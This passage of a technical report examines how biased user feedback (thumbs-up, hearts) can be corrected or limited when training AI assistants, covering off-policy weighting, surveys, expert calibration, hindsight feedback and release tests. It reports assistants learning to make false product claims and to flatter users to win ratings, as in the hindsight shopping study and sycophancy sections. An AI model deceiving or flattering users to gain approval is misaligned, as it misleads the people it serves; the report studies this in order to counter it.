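Long replies cause a further problem because a reply's weight is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If the new model is 5% more likely than the old one to write each of 200 tokens, the weight is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. If it is 5% less likely, the weight is about 1/29,000. A few replies can then dominate the estimate. *VESPO* (2026) calls uncorrected weights impractical because their variance grows exponentially with length.

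Zhang, Ye and colleagues give a formula for this growth. If the token ratios are independent and each has variance *v*, the weight for a reply of *T* tokens has variance

(1 + *v*)^*T* − 1.

If the ratios typically differ from 1 by 10%, *v* is 0.01. The variance is then 6.3 for a 200-token reply and about 21,000 for a 1,000-token reply. A common rule of thumb divides the number of examples by one plus this variance. By that rule, a million logged replies are equivalent to about 137,000 unweighted ones at 200 tokens, but only 48 at 1,000 tokens.

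### Smaller weights and what they give up

Swaminathan and Joachims cap each weight at a maximum *M*, much as search engineers clip small propensities. With *M* = 10, the weight of 17,000 becomes 10. The cap makes the estimate far more stable but removes most of the correction where the two models differ most. Swaminathan and Joachims also penalise variance, so training favours policies whose performance can be estimated reliably from the log, and these tend to resemble the old policy.

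Recent methods for language models change the weight itself. Zhang, Ye and colleagues compare four versions. The third column gives the weight at token 100 of the 200-token reply above.

| Weight | Calculation | Value at token 100 | Unbiased? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reply | Product of all token ratios | about 17,000 | Yes |
| Cumulative | Product up to the current token | about 130 | Yes, with token-level scores |
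| Single token (GRPO) | Ratio for the current token | 1.05 | No |
| Length-normalised (GSPO) | Geometric mean of all token ratios | 1.05 | No |

Practical systems commonly use single-token ratios and accept an approximate result, according to *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026). These ratios don't account for how likely the new model would have been to write the preceding words.

The cumulative weight accounts for the preceding words and leaves out the later ones, which add noise. It did best on average in tests on competition mathematics. However, the proof that it is unbiased assumes that each token has its own score, which depends only on the text so far. The experiments used one score for the whole solution. A thumbs-up also applies to the whole reply, so it depends partly on later words that the old model wrote, and the cumulative weight doesn't correct for those.

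Fresh data may need little correction. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, trained a small model on a number puzzle and updated it twice on each batch of its own answers. Removing the importance weights made almost no difference to stability, but removing the clipping that limits how far each update can move the model often made training unstable. The puzzle's answers could be checked automatically, and the data was never more than a couple of updates old. A company that retrains within hours, as Cursor does, may be in a similar position, unlike one that reuses last year's ratings.

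### Learning when the old system had no randomness

Some products always show their highest-scoring output. The old system's probability is then 1 for the output it chose and 0 for all others, so dividing by that probability doesn't correct the bias. *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging* (Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler, 2017) studies this problem in machine translation, where commercial systems usually work this way.

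If training rewards a model for giving logged translations high probability, in proportion to their feedback, the model can score well by raising all of them to probability 1, including the bad ones. The researchers first divided each probability by the average probability over the log, so that raising a bad translation's probability takes weight away from good ones. Training could still concentrate on the few translations with the highest rewards and neglect the rest, so they then added a model that predicts rewards for translations the old system never showed, as in doubly robust estimation.

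They tested both on translations of TED talks and news. The scores are in BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

| System | TED talks | News |
|---|---|---|
| Original system | 22.76 | 25.27 |
| Reweighting | +0.67 | +0.94 |
| Reweighting and predicted rewards | +1.41 | +1.05 |
| The same, with predictions scaled to reduce variance | +2.02 | +1.13 |
| System tuned on human translations | +2.82 | +2.81 |

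Random logging raised the best TED result only to +2.09. Lawrence and colleagues suggest that varied inputs had already supplied the missing exploration, because the same phrase gets different translations in different sentences. Assistants may benefit in the same way, since users ask similar questions in many forms. However, the study simulated feedback by comparing each translation with a human one, so every output had an informative score, whereas few responses in an assistant's log have a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

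Estimating a new system's quality was harder than improving it. Using 10,000 randomly logged sentences, the researchers tried to predict the BLEU score of the system tuned on human translations. The doubly robust estimate was about 8 points too high for TED and 6.6 for news. Scaling the predictions reduced these errors to 6.1 and 1.0. The systems were less than 3 points apart, so most of these estimates were too inaccurate to compare them.

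### Treating similar replies alike

An assistant can say nearly the same thing in many ways, and calculating a separate weight for each exact wording ignores that similarity. *Prompt Optimization with Logged Bandit Data* (Kiyohara, Cao and colleagues, 2025) calculates weights for neighbourhoods of similar sentences instead. Suppose the old model asked a clarifying question in 1% of its replies and the new one does so in 10%. Any particular wording may have a tiny probability under both models, with an erratic ratio between them, but the weight for clarifying questions as a group is 10.

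The researchers tested this on a system that chooses one of 1,000 prompts to make a fixed language model describe a film. With 50,000 logged examples, their method improved the descriptions about five times as much as the alternatives did on average. In a simpler simulation with 1,000 options, it did better with 500 examples than the alternatives, including a doubly robust method, did with 8,000. The feedback came from a simulator based on film ratings, so the method remains untested on feedback from real users.

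Grouping similar replies works if they get similar reactions. Wide groups reduce variance but introduce bias when reactions differ within a group. This is a particular risk for factual answers, where adding "not" may make an answer wrong while barely changing its measured similarity to the original.

*Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback* (2024) adapts another idea from search, using lists of replies that people have ranked to estimate how well a different model would match their preferences. People rank every reply in each list, so no feedback is missing, but ordinary product use rarely produces such rankings.

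A reward model can also supply the predictions for a doubly robust estimate. But the weights are so unstable for long replies that engineers must clip them heavily, and the estimate then depends mostly on the reward model.

All these methods estimate how many reactions a new model would get, but users may react for bad reasons. Even a perfect off-policy correction of Meta's data would have given farewells credit for hearts that users left when ending a conversation. Also correcting for users who approve but don't react would require a second propensity, the chance that an approving user reacts, which can't be estimated from the model's saved probabilities.

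### Controlling for known nuisances

Regression offers a more modest correction, of the kind used in style control and two-tower models. For single reactions, the model can be

log-odds of a reaction = *r*(*x*, *y*) + *c*₁*z*₁ + *c*₂*z*₂ + …,

where each *z* is a nuisance, each *c* is its estimated effect, and only *r* serves as the reward.

Regression is well suited to correcting for influences outside the reply, such as delays from busy servers and how generously each user rates. To correct for generosity, engineers can give each user a separate constant, so that the model learns by comparing the same person's reactions to different replies. This requires some people to use the assistant for more than one task, just as two-tower models need some documents to appear at more than one rank. If nobody used the assistant for both coding and companionship, engineers couldn't tell from the log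 whether companionship replies were better or companionship users were more generous.

Controlling for tone or length, as style control does, can remove real differences in quality. A different mistake is to control for something the reply caused. Since users often react at the end of a conversation, an engineer might adjust for whether a message was the last one. But users may leave because the reply solved their problem. Suppose reply A solves it for 800 of 1,000 users and reply B for 400 of 1,000. Everyone whose problem is solved leaves, and 2% of them press thumbs-up. That rate is the same for both replies, so adjusting for the last message can hide A's advantage.

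| | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Users who leave satisfied | 800 | 400 |
| Thumbs-up | 16 | 8 |
| Thumbs-up rate, all replies | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Thumbs-up rate, last messages only | 2% | 2% |

If the other users all continue, the adjustment removes A's entire advantage. Controlling for the number of turns before the reply avoids this, because the reply can't affect earlier turns.

Regression also can't control for variables that nobody measured. Hager and colleagues advise engineers to check whether a click model's errors correlate with where the old ranker placed documents. An assistant's developers could similarly check whether the reward model's errors vary with the task or the age of the conversation. The check would reveal reactions the model predicts badly, but not approval that users never expressed.

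The table below lists the condition for each correction and how far assistant logs meet it.

| Correction | Condition | Do assistant logs meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Random placement | The company controls the order, and items can change places | Yes for side-by-side choices; it doesn't apply to single replies |
| Intervention harvesting | Different systems put the same item in different places | Rarely, because assistants write new text each time; random order is easier |
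| Position-based IPS | Propensity is known and depends on something separate from quality | No for single replies |
| Affine correction for trust | Approval rates for right and wrong answers are known | Only with a checked sample, and the rates change as the model's style changes |
| Constant propensity for all liked replies | Every liked reply is equally likely to draw a reaction | Roughly, for similar replies to the same request; no across tasks or types of reply |
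| ImplicitRM | The group probabilities are correct | Unknown, since the log alone can't confirm them |
| Off-policy weights | Saved probabilities, and enough overlap between the old and new models | Yes for short outputs and small updates; rarely for long replies from old models |
| Clipped weights | The bias from capping is smaller than the noise it removes | Often for recent data; with old data, little of the correction may remain |
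| Doubly robust estimation | Either the reward predictions or the unclipped weights are correct | Seldom for long replies, where the result depends mainly on the reward model |
| Regression control | The nuisance is measured and is neither part of the reply's quality nor a result of it | Yes for server delays and, with enough overlap, users' rating habits; only partly for length and tone |

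## What can be done where reweighting does not help?

Reweighting can't recover information that the log never contained, such as the opinion of a silent user or a mistake that nobody noticed. A company can collect that information separately or limit how much the feedback affects the model.

### Asking at random moments

A product can pick replies at random and ask users to rate them. The requests then cover clarifying questions as well as final answers, and farewells get no more requests than their share of traffic. But users still decide whether to answer. *Scalable Online Survey Framework* (2019), which discusses surveys inside software products, calls this second problem nonresponse bias. If a share *r* of users respond, then

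respondents' average − true average = (1 − *r*) × (respondents' average − nonrespondents' average).

Suppose the company in the earlier coding example asks for a rating on a random half of its replies and gets these invented results.

| | No request | Request |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | 0.8% | 16% |
| Thumbs-down | 1% | 8% |
| No rating | 98.2% | 76% |

Both rows below fit all of these figures.

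| Satisfied users | Satisfied users who rate, without and with a request | Dissatisfied users who rate, without and with a request |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% and 20% | 5% and 40% |
| 20% | 4% and 80% | 1.25% and 10% |

In both rows, asking for a rating makes satisfied users 20 times as likely to give one and dissatisfied users 8 times as likely. The experiment measures how much asking raises the response rate, but not the starting rate, so it can't show how many users are satisfied. Swap experiments in search also measure only ratios, but the ratio between two ranks is the same for every document. To compare coding with companionship, the company would need the starting rates for both tasks.

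The experiment does show what the additional respondents think, provided that the request doesn't change anyone's opinion or put off people who would have rated anyway:

approval among additional respondents = (rise in thumbs-up) ÷ (rise in all ratings).

In the example, this is 15.2/22.2, or 68%. It says nothing about the 76% who still don't answer.

### What happens when companies pay for answers

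*More Reviews May Not Help* (Fradkin and Holtz, 2021) describes an experiment in which Airbnb offered to pay for reviews of about 655,000 listings that had none. Guests who hadn't left a review about eight days after checkout received either an ordinary reminder or one that offered a $25 coupon for a review. The coupon raised the review rate from 24% to 37% and lowered the average rating from 4.48 to 4.41 stars. By the formula above, the additional reviewers gave about 4.3 stars on average, so they were somewhat less pleased than guests who reviewed without the coupon. Even with the coupon, most guests wrote nothing, and they were less likely to review stays that had led to a complaint.

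A higher response rate can also make the bias worse. In *Selection in Surveys*, Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues (2021) studied a survey about the Covid lockdown that Norway's statistics agency sent to a random sample of adults. The agency offered some people a 7% or 10% chance of winning a prepaid card worth about $110, and it could check everyone's earnings in official records.

| | No incentive | High incentive |
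|---|---|---|
| Response rate | 45.7% | 51.6% |
| Overestimate of average monthly earnings before the lockdown | $570 | $930 |

The true average was about $3,100. People who responded only because of the incentive earned even more than those who would have responded anyway, although the estimate of the difference is imprecise. Reweighting by age, sex, schooling and immigration status often increased the bias.

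Reminders changed the mix of respondents in the opposite direction. Dutz and colleagues explain this by distinguishing people who saw the invitation and declined from people who never noticed it. A model that accounted for both groups came closer to the truth than existing methods. An assistant's users may differ in the same way, since some dismiss a request for feedback and others don't see it.

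Small changes to a feedback request may not affect who responds enough to help correct nonresponse bias. *Correcting nonignorable nonresponse bias in turnout estimation using callback data* (2025) considered using four randomised features of an election survey, including its title and an advance postcard. These features had no clear effect on who responded, so the researchers used repeated contact attempts instead. Randomising the colour of a rating button would probably also have too little effect on who gives feedback.

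### Getting nearly everyone to answer

Without assumptions about the users who don't answer, the range of possible satisfaction rates is as wide as their share of the sample. In the example, 16% of users gave a thumbs-up when asked and 76% didn't answer, so anywhere from 16% to 92% could be satisfied. If 950 of 1,000 users answer and 770 are satisfied, the range narrows to between 77% and 82%. A small sample in which almost everyone answers is therefore more useful for estimating satisfaction than millions of voluntary ratings.

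The company can then use the sample to interpret its log. Users give coding replies an unprompted thumbs-up 0.8% of the time. Dividing that rate by 77% and 82%, the low and high estimates of the share of coding users who are satisfied, shows that between 0.98% and 1.04% of satisfied coding users press the button. With the same figures for companionship, the company could correct the comparison between the two tasks. It would need a much larger sample to estimate a separate rate for each kind of reply, such as drafts or clarifying questions.

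The US Current Population Survey gets about 95% of people to answer its employment question, according to Dutz and colleagues, but few companies could match a national statistics agency's effort. Payment alone is unlikely to achieve that rate. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), researchers offered participants $50 after a pilot in which payment substantially raised the response rate, but only 15% responded. A company could instead recruit a panel of users who agree in advance to rate whatever it selects. This would fill in the missing ratings, though people who join a panel may differ from those who don't.

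These experiments were run in surveys and a marketplace, so they show how people respond to requests in general but can't be used to predict the figures for an assistant. The main drawbacks of such requests are the payments and the interruptions. Even if everyone answered, the answers would measure only satisfaction.

### Checking a small random sample

To learn whether replies are correct, a company can have experts or automatic tests check a random sample. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, show how to combine a small trusted sample with a large set of cheap predictions. Let *f* be the prediction for a reply, available for all *N* replies, and *Y* the expert's verdict, available for *n* further replies. The estimate is

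(average of *f* over the *N* replies) − (average of *f* − *Y* over the *n* checked replies).

The second term measures how much the predictions overstate the truth. The result is right on average no matter how poor the predictions are, as long as the checked replies come from the same population and the predictor wasn't trained on them. Since most replies have no rating, *f* would usually come from a reward model that predicts users' reactions.

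The persuasive model from the earlier example is correct 60% of the time but satisfies 85% of users. Suppose a reward model predicts satisfaction perfectly on 100,000 replies, so its average prediction is 0.850. Experts check another 1,000 replies and find 609 correct, while the reward model predicts that 870 of them satisfied the user. As estimates of correctness, the predictions are too high by 0.870 − 0.609 = 0.261. The corrected estimate of the persuasive model's accuracy is therefore 0.850 − 0.261 = 0.589, or 58.9%.

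The experts' own figure of 60.9% was already unbiased, so the predictions are useful only if they make it more precise. *PPI++* (2023) points out that inaccurate predictions can make the margin of error larger than it would be with trusted labels alone. Its remedy is a weight λ on the predictions:

(average of *Y*) − λ × (average of *f* over the *n* replies − average of *f* over the *N* replies).

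Setting λ to 0 ignores the predictions, and setting it to 1 gives the original method. The estimate is unbiased at any fixed λ (*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, 2026). When *N* is large, the best λ is the covariance of *f* and *Y* divided by the variance of *f*, and here the best λ is 0.47.

| Method | Estimated share correct | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted satisfaction alone | 85.0% | ±0.2 |
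| Experts alone | 60.9% | ±3.0 |
| Combined, λ = 1 | 58.9% | ±3.1 |
| Combined, λ = 0.47 | 60.0% | ±2.9 |

Predicted satisfaction looks by far the most precise but is wrong by 25 points. Combining it with the experts' verdicts removes the bias, but nearly all the information then comes from the verdicts. The 100,000 predictions add only as much as about 130 more expert checks would. For the plain model, whose users notice more of its mistakes, they would add as much as about 390. User feedback can therefore add less to an expert sample when the model is better at making wrong answers convincing.

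Language models used as judges have a similar limit. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) show in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, correcting the judge's verdicts reduces the number of trusted labels needed by at most half.

### Using the trusted sample in training

The same correction can guide training. At each step, an algorithm calculates a gradient, the direction in which to adjust the model's parameters. It can calculate the gradient from the cheap labels, then correct it using the error measured on the trusted examples.

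Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, found that a full correction is noisy when trusted labels are scarce, so they apply only part of it. If *B* is the size of the cheap labels' bias and *S*/*n* is the noise that remains in the best fully corrected gradient with *n* trusted examples, the ideal share of the correction is approximately

*a* = *B*²/(*B*² + *S*/*n*).

When the squared bias equals the noise variance, the method makes half of the correction. It approaches the full correction as the number of trusted labels or the size of the bias increases. Like clipping in search, this leaves some bias but makes the estimate steadier.

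The researchers trained reward models on a public preference dataset, keeping 5% of its labels as the trusted sample. Other models supplied the cheap labels for the rest. The table shows how often each reward model chose the preferred reply in held-out pairs.

| Agreement of the cheap labels with people | Trusted labels only | Simple mixing | Full correction | Partial correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
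| 82% | 66% | 71% | 72% | 76% |
| 74% | 66% | 68% | 71% | 78% |
| 66% | 66% | 64% | 70% | 73% |
| 50% (chance) | 66% | 55% | 66% | 71% |

Adding a few trusted labels to a large pool of poor ones worked worse than using the trusted labels alone. According to *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026), simple mixing doesn't generally remove bias and may reinforce it.

Some of the gains from partial correction are hard to explain. Labels that agree with people only at chance level seem to improve accuracy by five points, though they should contain no useful information. Partial correction also did better with the 74% labels than with the 82% ones. The table gives no margins of error, so part of this may be random variation. No experiment used reactions from real users, whose biases may be harder to correct because they vary with the task and the user.

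Calibration takes expert time, and someone has to read users' conversations, which raises privacy concerns. The sample must include unrated replies, because experts who check only replies with a thumbs-down would not measure the error across all replies. The company also has to repeat the calibration as the model changes. Random samples are also poor at finding rare harm. If one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, a random sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing no harmful conversations, and reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 conversations.

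### Asking after the consequences are known

Experts can judge whether an answer was correct, but not always whether it helped the person who asked. Users may be able to judge that later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation).

One experiment used a simulated shop in which an assistant advises a customer on three products. The assistant can see the products' features, but the customer has to ask about them. For example, a customer who needs an 8K television might ask which models have that resolution. If the customer rates the assistant immediately, the rating depends on whether they believe the answer, so the assistant can raise it by claiming that a television has 8K when it doesn't. With hindsight feedback, the customer gives the rating after learning whether the purchase met the requirement. A false claim then no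 longer helps, because the outcome depends on the product's real features.

The language model Llama-3.1-70B simulated the customers and the outcomes, and compared pairs of conversations. The researchers collected 10,000 training comparisons in each setting, and trained some models on immediate judgements and others on judgements made with hindsight. During training on immediate judgements, the simulated customers' satisfaction rose while the real value of their purchases fell.

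Liang and colleagues then tested two of the trained models, both based on Llama-3-8B, with 200 people. Each participant received a shopping requirement, consulted one of the models, decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Buyers could also return the product, which counted as regret.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
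|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The value is −1 for buying an unsuitable product and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so the maximum is 1. An A/B test based on immediate ratings would have found almost no difference between the two models.

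This is strong evidence that the timing of feedback matters when people soon discover the truth. But the participants were spending imaginary money on an assigned requirement, and the result could be worked out from the shop's complete list of facts. It is much harder to simulate what a landlord will say about a lease or how a partner will react to a message. Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate simulator gives the assistant no incentive to distort what it tells the user, but training could still favour bad advice if the simulator wrongly predicts that it will work.

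Hindsight can also be one-sided. People who bought nothing received no further information, so someone the assistant had talked out of a good purchase had no reason to lower their rating.

Instead of using simulation, a company could ask a random sample of real users a week later how things turned out. This would catch some regret, but not mistakes that users haven't discovered. Fewer people may answer, some outcomes will take longer than a week, and the training data would arrive later.

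### Why retention is a poor substitute

Retention, the share of users who come back, needs no survey and covers everyone. It can show that a novelty has worn off, for example if users enjoy a cheerful assistant for a week and then leave. Fradkin and Holtz use guests' later bookings as one sign of satisfaction, which suits a company that rents out places to stay.

People may return to an assistant because it helped them or because they have come to depend on it. Suppose someone needs the same spreadsheet formula every week. One assistant writes it each time, and another explains it well enough for the user to write it alone. The first gets 52 visits a year and the second may get one, although many people would prefer to learn. Cheng and colleagues found that flattery can also make people more inclined to return.

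Retention depends so little on any single reply that it is better suited to testing whole versions of an assistant than to training. Even for testing, it is suitable only alongside a measure of whether users were better off, such as the regret rate in the shopping study.

### Limiting what the feedback can do

A company that can't remove the bias can still limit the damage.

| Limit | What it protects against | Cost or remaining risk | Evidence |
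|---|---|---|---|
| Small weight alongside other rewards | User reactions dominating training | Less benefit from feedback, and no way to know a safe weight in advance | Meta tested two weights on live users, and safety violations rose at both |
| Counting the user score only when helpfulness is high | Popular but useless replies | Flaws that the helpfulness model misses | Proposed by Han and colleagues |
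| Using the score only to rank or filter training examples | Strange replies that reinforcement learning might discover | Bias builds up over repeated rounds | Meta does this for its AI characters |
| Using the score only for evaluation | Training directly towards the bias | Gives up the training signal, and choosing the top-scoring version still favours the bias | Meta's heart model predicted live reactions well |
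| Sycophancy tests that can block a release | Releasing a model with known kinds of flattery | Slower releases, and unfamiliar behaviour may pass | OpenAI adopted them in 2025 |

Requiring a minimum helpfulness score before user reactions count works best against obviously unhelpful replies, so a company would still need to give those reactions a low weight. Suppose a useful answer scores 2 for helpfulness and 0 for predicted user reactions, while a misplaced goodbye scores 0.5 and 5. If the company adds the helpfulness score to the weighted reaction score, the goodbye ranks higher whenever the weight exceeds 0.3. If reactions count only for replies that score at least 1 for helpfulness, the useful answer ranks higher at any weight. But a flattering reply that scores 1.5 and 5 meets the requirement and ranks above the useful answer at any weight above 0.1.

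The effect of filtering depends on how much the company discards. If 20% of a model's replies are flattering and the company removes the lowest-scoring quarter of all replies, flattering replies can make up at most 27% of the rest (0.20/0.75). In the earlier best-of-four example, their share reached 59%. Even the milder filter could raise the share to 84% after five rounds if each new model learned to imitate the previous model's filtered replies. The company can reduce this risk by using user feedback only to discard clear failures and by restarting from an earlier model.

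Of these limits, only release tests check the model's behaviour regardless of its cause, so they can also catch sycophancy from other stages of training. In a simple test, testers ask the model the same question on behalf of people who want opposite answers. A tenant who wants to leave early and a landlord who wants the tenant to stay should get the same reading of the lease. Such a test could still miss a model that flatters only users who seem vulnerable, as standard benchmarks did in the simulations by Williams and colleagues. To detect that, testers would have to repeat the questions with different user histories, including some that show signs of gullibility or dependence, and compare the answers.
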